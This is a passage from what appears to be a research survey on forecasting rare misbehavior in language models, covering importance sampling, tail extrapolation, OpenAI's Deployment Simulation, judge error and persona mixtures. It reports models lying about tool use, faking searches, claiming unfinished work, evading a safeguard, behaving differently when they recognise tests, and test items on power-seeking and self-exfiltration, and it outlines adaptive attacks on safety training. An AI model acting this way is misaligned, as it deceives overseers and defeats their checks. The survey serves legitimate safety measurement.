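Schwarzer and Niekum could measure their forecast errors only because they had a deployment-sized set of queries to compare against. Checking any of these methods requires a known answer, which usually comes from brute-force sampling. Such sampling is impractical at the low probabilities the methods are meant to estimate, so published checks fall far short of the scale of real use.

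The table shows how far researchers have checked each method. The ratio is the number of samples behind the known answer divided by the number the method used. The Gumbel-tail and Beta methods forecast what happens over many queries or attempts, so their rows give the size of the largest simulated deployment instead of a probability. The last row is Deployment Simulation, in which OpenAI replays past conversations with a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared its forecasts with what happened after release.

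| Method | Type of model | Type of behavior | Smallest probability checked | Ratio | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling over queries (Wu and Hilton) | Transformers with one to four layers | A single token | 10⁻⁹ | About 65,000 | Gradients |
| Activation extrapolation with QLD (Wu and Hilton) | Transformers with one to four layers | A single token | 10⁻⁹ | About 65,000 | Activations and output matrix |
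| Iterative unalignment (Yang and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small and a small Gemma-2 | Artificial events, such as particular tokens appearing | About 10⁻⁹ | Separate reference estimates | Parameters and gradients |
| Transition path sampling (Dorman and colleagues) | Story model, 8 million parameters | Unreadable story | About 10⁻⁶ | About 1 | Ability to continue a partial response |
| Weighted ensemble sampling (Liu and colleagues) | Story model, 33 million parameters | Toxic story | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | About 70 | Partial responses, and activations for the best version |
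| Steered proposal (Angell and colleagues) | Open-weight chat models | Harmful response | About 10⁻⁴ | 10 to 20 | Activations and token probabilities |
| Gumbel-tail method, fixed wording (Jones and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku | One exact sentence | Worst of 90,000 queries | 10 to 900 | Token probabilities |
| Gumbel-tail method, sampled responses (Jones and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | A keyword anywhere in the response | Worst of 10,000 queries | Up to 100 | Responses only |
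| Beta method (Feng and colleagues) | Models including GPT-4.1-mini | Successful attack | Success within 1,000 attempts | 10 | Responses only |
| Deployment Simulation (Williams and colleagues) | GPT-5 series | 20 kinds of misbehavior | About 10⁻⁵ | 1 to 4 | Past user conversations |

Eshra and colleagues also compared RARETRAP with naive sampling, but only for moderately rare behaviors.

The brute-force checks of probabilities near 10⁻⁹ all concern single tokens in transformers with at most four layers. Yang and colleagues reached similar probabilities in larger models, but also used artificial events. For models like those companies sell, researchers have checked the tail forecasts only up to about 100,000 distinct queries. ChatGPT received that many messages about every three seconds in June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues.

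Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated deployments were small enough to serve as test sets. They expect the forecasts to extend to billions of queries because this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic scale. "Slightly" understates the difference, since going from 1,000 queries to 90,000 covers about two orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 to one day of ChatGPT messages covers more than six. When they forecast the risk for 90,000 queries from 900, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Nobody has published a comparable figure for an extrapolation by a factor of a million.

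These checks also have a limitation that a larger computing budget would not remove. In nearly all of them, the known answer and the test used queries from the same artificial source, so even a perfect score would not show how well a forecast holds for real users. Deployment Simulation is the main exception.

### Replaying real conversations

Deployment Simulation works as follows:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
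2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses for kinds of misbehavior that nobody was tracking yet, and add them to the list.
4. Fix the instructions for a judge for each kind of misbehavior, and count how many responses it flags.
5. After release, apply the same judge to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the conversations used the "Thinking" versions of these models and came from users who let OpenAI use their data. The researchers left out business customers, the API, the coding agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the results describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

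For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior, from sexual content to lying about tool use. They filed a first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then improved the simulation and filed their final forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use, but did not look at the real rates until the next day. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

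According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 responses:

| Behavior | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
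| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

A developer deciding whether to release a model may care most about whether a misbehavior will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across the three releases, the real rate of some type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

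The simulation did less well against the much simpler forecast that every rate will stay the same. The study's main registered hypothesis was that the simulation would beat this forecast, and the results did not support it. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviors, but its average score was slightly worse. It scored better on eight of the 11 behaviors whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and on three of the other nine. This split somewhat favors the simulation, because a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on behaviors selected for having changed, and nobody knows before a release which ones those will be.

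The second hypothesis was that the simulation would be more accurate than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts. The test gave a p-value of 0.047 after the researchers corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates. They made that correction after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmatory.

### The largest errors and the lowest rates

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. Bad luck in sampling cannot explain this error, because 200,000 responses would contain about 70 cases at the real rate, and the forecast corresponds to about three.

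To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Since the users and the model were the same, any gap between those results and the real rates had to come from the simulation. This gap accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated responses differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. Later releases will show whether the large errors disappear. Until then, a developer who sees an alarming forecast can't easily tell whether the model or the simulation is responsible.

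Deployment Simulation counts events and does not extrapolate, so it has the same limits as naive sampling. OpenAI says the lowest rate it could measure in these experiments was one in 200,000 messages. A behavior with that rate across all of ChatGPT's messages in mid-2025 would have occurred about 13,000 times a day. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

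The search for unknown kinds of misbehavior has a higher detection limit. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any new kind that appeared at least ten times in the sample of 700,000 conversations. This let them rule out new kinds that occur more often than about 2.9 times in 100,000. The evidence for the assumption is thin because calculator hacking was the only new kind they knew of in this period. The audit would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1, where it was fairly common.

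One suggestion for rarer failures is importance sampling, which means choosing conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correcting for that choice. This would combine Deployment Simulation's realistic queries with methods that can estimate low probabilities. It would still miss failures that depend on a new model ability if the old conversations never use it.

### Forecasts from public conversations

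Outsiders cannot replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave more, the WildChat forecasts were correct in 64 percent of comparisons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

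Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models and 19 kinds of misbehavior. They found that 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate.

Estimates from WildChat were least accurate for six kinds of misbehavior involving tools and longer tasks, such as claiming to have finished work that the model had not done. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors for these were about 37 times larger than for the rest. A few extreme cases probably account for much of that figure, since the paper reports an average error of only a factor of 3.6 for a group of eight misbehaviors that includes all six. The weakness is unsurprising, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting.

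Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in a ranking made with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put them in almost the same order. This could mean that ordinary conversations reveal how a model behaves when the stakes are high. They also offer a more cautious reading, that common failures such as made-up facts drive both rankings. In that case, neither ranking would help much in predicting rare and severe behavior.

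### A judge that is wrong once in 10,000 times

All the rates from Deployment Simulation are rates at which a judge flagged responses. For rare behaviors, these can be very different from the rates at which the behavior occurs. If θ is the true rate, s the share of real cases that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless responses that it flags by mistake, then

apparent rate = sθ + f(1 − θ)

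Suppose the true rate is 10⁻⁶, and the judge flags 90 percent of real cases and one in 10,000 harmless responses. In ten million responses, it would flag about nine of the ten real cases and about 1,000 harmless responses, so the apparent rate would be about 10⁻⁴, a hundred times too high. The same problem arises at much higher rates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a violation with a true rate of 0.1 percent, where a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of all flags wrong.

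Solving the equation for θ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for language model judges:

θ = (apparent rate − f) / (s − f)

The correction is exact if s and f are known, but for rare behaviors it subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In the example, underestimating f by 1 percent of its value would give a corrected rate of 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, about twice the true rate, and overestimating it by the same amount would give a negative rate. Measuring f to within 1 percent would take about 10,000 false alarms, so people would have to label about 100 million harmless responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the judge is poor, because s − f is then small.

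Having people read the flagged responses takes much less work. The example has only about 1,000 of them, which careful readers would narrow down to the nine real cases. This works for any method that produces examples, but activation extrapolation produces none, so its estimates keep all of the judge's errors.

Reviewing the cases a judge flags does not reveal the ones it missed. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined judges of software agents that handle customers' transactions and found that a judge detected only about a fifth of the known patterns of failure. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing, so the correction had no signal to use. Without separate human labels, a rate of zero from such a judge does not put an upper limit on the true rate.

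Deployment Simulation uses the same judge to label responses before and after release, so comparing the forecast with the outcome cannot reveal whether the judge flags harmless responses or misses real cases. If it wrongly flagged two harmless responses in every 100,000 before release, it would probably do about the same afterward, and the forecast would look accurate even for a behavior that never occurs. Several of the measured rates are below five in 100,000. OpenAI had validated the judges for earlier work, but the median error of 1.5 still measures how well the simulation predicts the judge's flags. Some judges also need to read the model's written reasoning to recognize deception, and would miss more cases if future models revealed less of their reasoning.

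### Users who change and attackers who adapt

Deployment Simulation also provides some of the best evidence on how much ordinary changes in use matter. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 respond to conversations from GPT-5.2's time and from its own. The rates of misbehavior on the two sets differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. Most of the average errors with WildChat were within a factor of three, even though its conversations were two to three years old.

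These results are reassuring for behaviors that occur at least a few times in 100,000 responses, because such rates average over many kinds of query. If a behavior depends on one rare kind of query, its rate can change as fast as that query's popularity. Even among the more common behaviors, the typical behavior's rate varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. A forecast that gives one number for a whole deployment leaves out this variation.

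Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release. A developer could keep measuring elicitation probabilities on live queries, refit the line, and estimate how much longer the deployment can run at low risk. The queries would come from current users, and each forecast would need to cover only the near future. This would not help with a failure that must not happen even once in the first week.

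Attackers are harder to forecast because they choose each query based on the last response. Suppose one query in 100,000 defeats a model's safety training. Someone trying queries at random would need about 100,000 attempts. Now suppose an attacker can tell which of ten rewordings came closest, and that building on the best one makes success ten times as likely. Five rounds of this would take about 50 attempts. The attacker is doing splitting by hand, without having to keep track of the probabilities. A forecast that assumes independent queries is accurate for the random search but greatly underestimates the adaptive attacker's chance of success.

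Replayed conversations contain real attacks, but people aimed them at the previous model. If someone rewrote a request three times because the old model kept refusing, the simulation shows how the new model handles the fourth version, but not what the person would have tried next. Williams and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their estimates. That is good evidence about average users but poor evidence about a small number of determined attackers.

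### Models that recognize a test

A forecast also assumes that the model responds to a test query as it would to the same query from a user. Suppose a model misbehaves in one real conversation in 10,000, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 99 percent of the test queries, the measured rate will be one in a million, a hundred times too low. A larger test would measure this rate more precisely but would not correct the error. Extrapolation would not correct it either, because the highest scores in the test would also be too low.

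Williams and colleagues measured how recognizable different tests are by showing GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asking whether each was a test or real use. It labeled 98.9 to 100 percent of conversations from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones. Its labels seemed to depend mostly on obvious signs, such as questions in exam format.

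They also searched the model's written reasoning for signs that it was thinking about being tested or overseen:

| Source of conversations | Reasoning about being in an alignment test | Any reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment Simulation | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The simulation is much closer to real use than the other tests, but GPT-5.2 was continuing its own past conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations written partly by an older one, and a capable model might notice that the earlier responses are not its own. For a behavior with a rate of one in a million, it would matter if the model recognized the test in even a small share of conversations and those happened to be the dangerous ones.

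The tail forecasts rest on less evidence. Jones and colleagues did not report how easily the tested models could distinguish the machine-written queries from real users' queries. RARETRAP's garbled prompts are even less like ordinary messages.

### When a query is no longer the unit

A coding agent may take hundreds of actions in response to one request, such as reading files, running programs and sending data over a network. Its developer has to decide whether to measure risk per action, per run or per hour of work, because the same rate per action can produce very different rates per run. Suppose each run has 300 actions and, on average, one action in a million is harmful. If harmful actions occur independently, about one run in 3,300 contains one. If they come in bursts of 100, because an agent that has taken one harmful action tends to take more, only about one run in 330,000 is affected,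 but each of those runs does far more damage.

Tool use poses a further problem, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees. The imitating model could consult the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A separate model was then shown pairs of runs and asked to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had none of this information, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of it, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

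When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's runs with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehavior were close to those in the real runs. This is encouraging for common misbehavior, but rare misbehavior may depend on rare events in the environment. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead to it. A model imitating the environment could produce runs that the comparison model almost never distinguishes from real ones, yet leave out a one-in-10,000 tool failure that leads to misbehavior.

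Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to multi-turn conversations by having a model play the user. The weights would still use the exact probability of each response, but the result would hold only for the simulated user. No published study has yet checked a tail forecast on long agent runs, where 100,000 distinct queries would require 100,000 complete runs.

### What system cards report

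OpenAI's system cards, which describe a model's tests and known risks at release, report the share of unsafe responses to Challenging Prompts for the GPT-5 series. This share helps compare models on difficult cases, but it does not estimate how often a behavior occurs. For extremism, the share was 0.0 percent for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, although the actual rate rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4.

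OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests from real use and to attacks by human red-teamers. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the system card also includes a deployment simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many flags for severe misalignment as Sol. Astra never tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review, whereas Sol did so 5 percent of the time. Even if Astra could have made such an attempt in all 54,000 tasks, seeing none rules out only rates above about one in 18,000.

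None of these figures extrapolates to events too rare for the test to show. The 2026 cards could still contain a tail estimate elsewhere, but that would depart from OpenAI's method as of June, when Williams and colleagues still listed estimating tail risks as future work. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

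## How dependence on a character changes the estimates

A model may answer harmlessly in almost every conversation and harmfully in the few where its responses take on a different character. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) notes that a persona can score low under a model's default prompt and high when a system prompt asks for it. So a test on ordinary queries mostly measures the usual character. The resulting error in an estimate depends on how the probability of the other character varies from query to query and how often that character shows the target behavior.

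### A sum over characters

If B is the target behavior and c stands for a character, the elicitation probability of a query x is

p(x) = Σ P(c | x) × P(B | x, c)

where the sum runs over all characters. The first factor is the chance that the query brings out character c, and the second is the chance that this character then shows the behavior.

Suppose a patient asks the pharmacy's chatbot about a prescribed drug. The usual character gives the bad advice once in a million responses. A second character, a healer who distrusts medicine, appears in one response in 10,000 and gives the bad advice 40 percent of the time. The elicitation probability is then about 10⁻⁶ + 0.0001 × 0.4, or 4.1 × 10⁻⁵. The healer gives about 98 percent of the bad advice, even though it rarely appears.

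Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) use a similar sum for a different purpose in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They write a model's distribution over text as a weighted sum of a well-behaved part and an ill-behaved part, and a prompt changes the weights. They prove that if the two parts are different enough and the ill-behaved part has any weight, some prompt will make the model behave like that part. For example, if its weight starts at one in a million and each sentence of a prompt multiplies its odds by 2.7, about 14 sentences bring it to even odds. The proof does not establish how often a model will receive such a prompt.

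In *R²A*, Zhang, You and colleagues (2026) separate the same two factors, which they call persona selection and persona realization. They describe the decomposition as functional, so it does not require the model to contain a separate part for each step.

The sum is a simplified analytical model. Wolf and colleagues' argument applies to any language model, so the fact that a model can be written as a mixture is not evidence that it has characters. The sum is useful only if researchers can recognize a character independently of the target behavior and measure both factors. It also assumes that a single character from a list produces the whole response. Real responses may blend characters or drift between them, and Zhang and colleagues use a continuous state instead of a list.

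Some failures may not come from any character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026, *The Persona Selection Model*) argue that a model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training on text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They leave open how much of a model's behavior this explains, and whether agency could also come from outside the Assistant. The sum therefore needs a term for behavior that no listed character accounts for, and nobody knows how large that term is.

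In a LessWrong discussion of *the persona selection model*, one commenter expects large amounts of reinforcement learning to distort the existing character instead of switching to a new one. P(B | x, c) would then rise for the usual character, and a search for a rare character would find nothing. Another commenter objects that the theory explains results only after they are known. When training on insecure code made models misbehave much more broadly, supporters counted it as evidence for the theory, but the commenter thinks they could have explained the opposite result equally well. Someone disputes this in a reply, arguing that the code looked malicious and not merely careless. The objection matters for estimation because the sum helps a developer only if someone can measure its factors before the behavior appears.

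### When the character's probability rises smoothly

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the first factor as a belief that the model updates as it processes the context. The odds of a character are its probability divided by the probability that it is absent. In their account,

log odds given the context = log prior odds + log [P(context | c) / P(context | not c)]

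so each piece of evidence adds to the log odds. They tested this mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with personas such as psychopathy and narcissism. The model received up to 128 example answers in character and then had to say yes or no to a new statement. Its rate of matching answers rose slowly at first, then quickly around 50 percent, and then levelled off. Their formula also predicted the answers at steering strengths left out of the fit, with an average correlation of 0.98.

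The sudden rise in the middle can occur even when every example adds the same amount of evidence. Suppose a character has prior odds of one in a million and each example multiplies the odds by ten. The character's probability is 0.001 after three examples, 0.09 after five, 0.5 after six and 0.91 after seven. (Bigelow and colleagues found that later examples add less evidence than earlier ones, which stretches out the curve.) On a logarithmic scale, each of the first five examples raises the probability by almost the same amount. A test that finds only tiny probabilities can therefore provide information about much riskier queries.

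In the worked example of the Gumbel-tail method, the behavior's probability was above 10⁻⁶ for 1 percent of queries and above 10⁻⁴ for 0.1 percent, which gave a forecast of 0.065 for the worst query in a million. The "smooth" column below gives the true values if these probabilities come from a single character that always shows the behavior and whose log odds are normally distributed across queries. The "capped" column is for a character that shows the behavior only 3 percent of the time, and whose log odds are also normally distributed but with a different mean and spread. Both cases have the same top 1 percent and top 0.1 percent in the test.

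| Queries | Forecast | Smooth | Capped at 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 100,000 | 0.017 | 0.11 | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.065 | 0.69 | 0.030 |

In the smooth case, the forecast is about half the true value when it extends the test tenfold, and about a tenth of the true value when it extends the test a thousandfold. Such forecasts are still useful for probabilities that the test never came close to observing. The forecast would be exact if the share of queries with −log p below t were proportional to a fixed power of t, but nothing about characters guarantees this.

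The closest published test used system prompts to give Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities. Jones and colleagues treated each system prompt as a query and measured the model's probability of choosing the misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The Gumbel-tail forecasts of this probability for the worst system prompt were off by 0.06 orders of magnitude on average, or about 15 percent, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal fit. When no system prompt in the test had produced a probability above 0.5, the errors rose to 0.19 for the Gumbel-tail forecasts and 0.28 for the log-normal fit. Gumbel-tail forecasts of how many system prompts would exceed 0.5 were off by a factor of about 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the log-normal fit.

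These results suggest that risk varied fairly smoothly across the characters in that experiment. But one model wrote all the system prompts, which described assistants for fields such as sales and medicine, so few of the characters may have differed sharply from the rest. Jones and colleagues also caution that multiple-choice answers may not reflect how the model behaves on open-ended tasks. They also combined answers to ten questions about the same trait, which comes closer to measuring a character than a single answer does. On this combined measure, the Gumbel-tail method was about as accurate as the log-normal fit.

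### When the character seldom shows the behavior

A character that seldom shows the behavior caps the risk, as a filter that blocks most harmful responses does. In the capped case, no query can have an elicitation probability above 0.03, but the forecast exceeds 0.03 at about 240,000 queries and reaches 0.065 at a million, roughly twice the true value.

At 100,000 queries, the forecast is too low: it is 0.017, while the worst query has an elicitation probability of 0.024. The forecast becomes too high at larger numbers of queries. A developer therefore cannot rely on the cap to prevent underestimates.

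A cap on the probability of the behavior in one response also offers little protection against an attacker who can repeat a query. If responses are independent, an attacker who finds a query at the cap has an even chance of success within 23 attempts and a 95 percent chance within 99.

### When a rare query switches the character on

A system prompt that names a character can supply all the evidence for that character at once. Suppose one query in 100,000 contains such a prompt and has an elicitation probability of 0.5. A random test of 1,000 queries has a 99 percent chance of including none of these queries.

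Suppose 1 percent of the remaining queries have an elicitation probability above 10⁻¹² and 0.1 percent have one above 10⁻¹⁰. As the number of queries grows from 100 to 1,000, −log₁₀ p for the worst query falls from 12 to 10, so each further tenfold increase in queries multiplies this value by 5/6. At a million queries it is 12 × (5/6)⁴, or about 5.8, so the forecast probability for the worst query is about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

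A million real queries would include about ten that switch the character on, so the true worst-query risk is almost certainly 0.5, about 300,000 times the forecast. Those ten queries would produce five bad responses on average, so the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad response, is more than 99 percent. The fitted line implies a chance of less than one in 10,000.

In the 1 percent of tests that do include such a query, the forecast is too high. Nine of the ten highest scores are tiny probabilities and the other is 0.5, so the line through them rises so steeply that the forecast for a million queries is almost 1. A test of 1,000 queries is therefore unlikely to give a forecast near the right answer.

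### A proposal built for the wrong character

Importance sampling avoids extrapolation, but its proposal has to make the behavior common, and steering the model toward one character may not make the behavior more common from another. Suppose that on some query the model produces the behavior as a malicious character with probability 10⁻⁵ and as a careless one with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵, for a total elicitation probability of 5 × 10⁻⁵. A tester steers the model toward the malicious character until half of all responses are harmful ones from that character. Every other response becomes half as likely, so the probability of a harmful response from the careless character falls to 2 × 10⁻⁵.

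In 98 percent of tests with 1,000 samples, none of the harmful responses comes from the careless character. The tester then gets about 500 hits, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which give an estimate of 10⁻⁵. That estimate has an apparent error of 3 percent but is five times too low. In most of the other tests, a single careless response with a weight of 2 raises the estimate to about 0.002, which is 40 times too high. This is the same problem as the missed route in a search over queries, except that the proposal misses a character instead of a token.

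Bigelow and colleagues' account of steering suggests why this could happen. In their model, steering raises the prior odds of one persona against everything else, including any other character that shows the same behavior, so those other characters become less likely.

Angell and colleagues tested their method on two models, using a steering vector and 20 leading questions for each of two traits, sycophancy and hallucination. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer trait. They compared both methods with brute-force counts, which include bad responses from every character, so close agreement suggests that steering missed no major source of the behavior on those questions. But 10,000 brute-force responses would have only about a one-in-three chance of including a harmful response from the careless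 character in the example.

Their automatic tuning would not solve the problem either, because its pool of harmful responses comes from models steered along the same vector. A better safeguard is to build a proposal for each suspected character, sample from each, and weight every response by its probability under the whole mixture. If a second proposal made the careless character's harmful responses equally common, 1,000 samples split between the two would contain about 250 hits from each character. The mixture would still lack a proposal for any character that nobody suspects.

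### Activations that become extreme together

A character can also affect many activations at once, which is a problem for methods that treat them as independent. Let a and b be two parts of an activation vector, and suppose the behavior occurs when their sum exceeds 12. On most inputs, each part follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On one input in 1,000, a character appears and both standard deviations triple.

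The two parts are uncorrelated, because the sign of one gives no information about the sign of the other. But they are dependent, because an extreme value of a makes it likely that the character is present and that b is extreme too. When the character is present, the sum has a standard deviation of 4.24 and exceeds 12 with probability 0.0023. Inputs without the character add almost nothing, so the overall probability is about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶.

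QLD breaks this link between a and b by combining the a of each input with the b of every other input. A part affected by the character is then nearly always paired with an unaffected one. The sum of such a pair has a standard deviation of 3.16 and exceeds 12 with probability 7.4 × 10⁻⁵. These mixed pairs make up 0.2 percent of all pairs, so the estimate is about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, or 16 times too low.

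Parulekar and Liu found that QLD mostly overestimated the probabilities of rare tokens, so a shared cause of this kind was probably not the main source of error in their tests. But their models were small and trained only to predict text and code, and a model trained to act as an assistant might depart from independence differently.

GA-AMLS would have the same difficulty with its default prior, which also assumes independence. The standard multivariate Student-t distribution suits the example better, because it is equivalent to a normal distribution whose overall spread varies at random from one input to the next. It has a continuous range of spreads, while the example has just two, and it would still have to give the right probability to the large spreads that the character produces.

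### Bad replies that come in clusters

Calculations of aggregate risk usually assume one response per query. In a conversation, the model's earlier replies become part of the context for later ones, so a character that has appeared once may persist.

Suppose a rogue character takes over one conversation in a million from the start and shows the behavior in half of its replies. The usual character shows it once in 100 million replies. The first reply then shows the behavior with probability 5.1 × 10⁻⁷. If it does, there is a 98 percent chance that the rogue character wrote it. If the same character writes the next reply, that reply shows the behavior with probability 0.49, nearly a million times the probability for the first reply.

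Clustering lowers the chance of seeing any bad replies, even if their average number stays the same. Suppose there are a million conversations with 20 replies each, and an average of one bad reply per million replies, for an expected total of 20. If bad replies occur independently, they will fall in about 20 different conversations, and at least one is almost certain. If they instead come from a character that lasts a whole conversation, the expected number of affected conversations is one, and the chance of seeing any bad replies falls to 63 percent. Any user who meets the character gets 20 bad replies.

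A test that finds no bad replies is also weaker evidence when replies in the same conversation depend on each other. Three million independent replies with no bad ones would put an upper bound of about one in a million on the rate per reply. If those replies came from 150,000 conversations and bad replies always filled a whole conversation, the test would contain only 150,000 independent trials, and the upper bound would be 20 times higher, at about two in 100,000.

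The rate may also rise as a conversation goes on. Under a further assumption about how similar the two parts of the model are, Wolf and colleagues prove that a user can bring out the ill-behaved part over several turns, even if each message is short. A test that uses only opening messages could not measure that risk.

### Observations that would tell the cases apart

A somewhat larger random test would not distinguish the smooth case from the capped one, because both have a worst-query risk of about 0.004 at 10,000 queries. A more direct check is to instruct the model to play the character and count how often it shows the behavior. If about 30 of 1,000 responses show the behavior, the estimated rate is about 3 percent, with a standard error of about half a percentage point. If the cap is real, stronger instructions should not raise the rate much further.

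Zhang and colleagues assume that a persona description influences the response only through the character it selects, but a description of a ruthless chemist may also work as a request for dangerous chemistry. A tester can check for this by bringing out the same character in several ways, such as instructions, example answers and steering. If the rates agree, they are more likely to depend on the character and not on the method used to elicit it.

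In the switched case, many elicitation probabilities are tiny, a few are near 0.5 and almost none are in between. A random test needs about 300,000 queries for a 95 percent chance of including even one that switches the character on. A developer who suspects a particular trigger can search past queries for it instead, though this doesn't help with triggers nobody has thought of. Ten million past queries would contain about 100 with the trigger, and sampling one response to each would yield about 50 bad ones. Multiplying the trigger's frequency by the rate of bad responses to it gives an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, with a relative error of about 14 percent. This takes 100 model responses, compared with ten million for naive sampling.

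Two proposals that each miss a different character should give different estimates. In the example, steering toward the malicious character usually gives 10⁻⁵, and steering equally strongly toward the careless one would usually give 4 × 10⁻⁵. Both estimates would have apparent errors of about 3 percent, so chance could not explain the difference. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because both proposals could miss the same third character.

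A shared cause in the activations can be detected in ordinary samples if it is common enough. In the example, about seven of 65,536 inputs should have both a and b more than 3 away from zero, whereas independence would predict fewer than one. If the character appeared in only one input in a million, there would be a 94 percent chance that none of the recorded activations came from it, and in that case the check would find nothing.

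Clustering is easiest to detect once a test has produced one bad reply. The tester can continue the conversation from that point several times with harmless messages and count how often the next reply is also bad. With the rogue character in the example, about half of the continuations would contain another bad reply, so ten would be enough to detect the clustering.

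## What experiments show about character-dependent behavior

Two experiments come closest to testing the estimators on characters. Jones and colleagues made forecasts across system prompts, and Angell and colleagues made estimates by steering models toward an unwanted trait. Neither experiment involved a rare character. Other researchers have measured how characters appear, though they did not estimate rare probabilities. Their results help show whether the smooth, capped or switched case is most realistic.

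### Forecasts across 100,000 system prompts

Jones and colleagues built their system prompts from a grid of 21 fields of work, 15 tones (such as patient or authoritative), three levels of detail and three levels of reliance on examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the model being tested, wrote 35 prompts for each of the 2,835 combinations, or 99,225 in total. It also wrote the 107 test questions. Of these, 41 were about seeking power, 33 about avoiding shutdown, and 33 about self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its parameters or other important information outside its developer's control.

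In one example, the system prompt describes a legal assistant, and a government agency asks the assistant whether it would prefer to analyze data for existing policies or create new ones. Choosing to create new policies counts as seeking power. Many of the questions may therefore measure a mild preference rather than a dangerous act.

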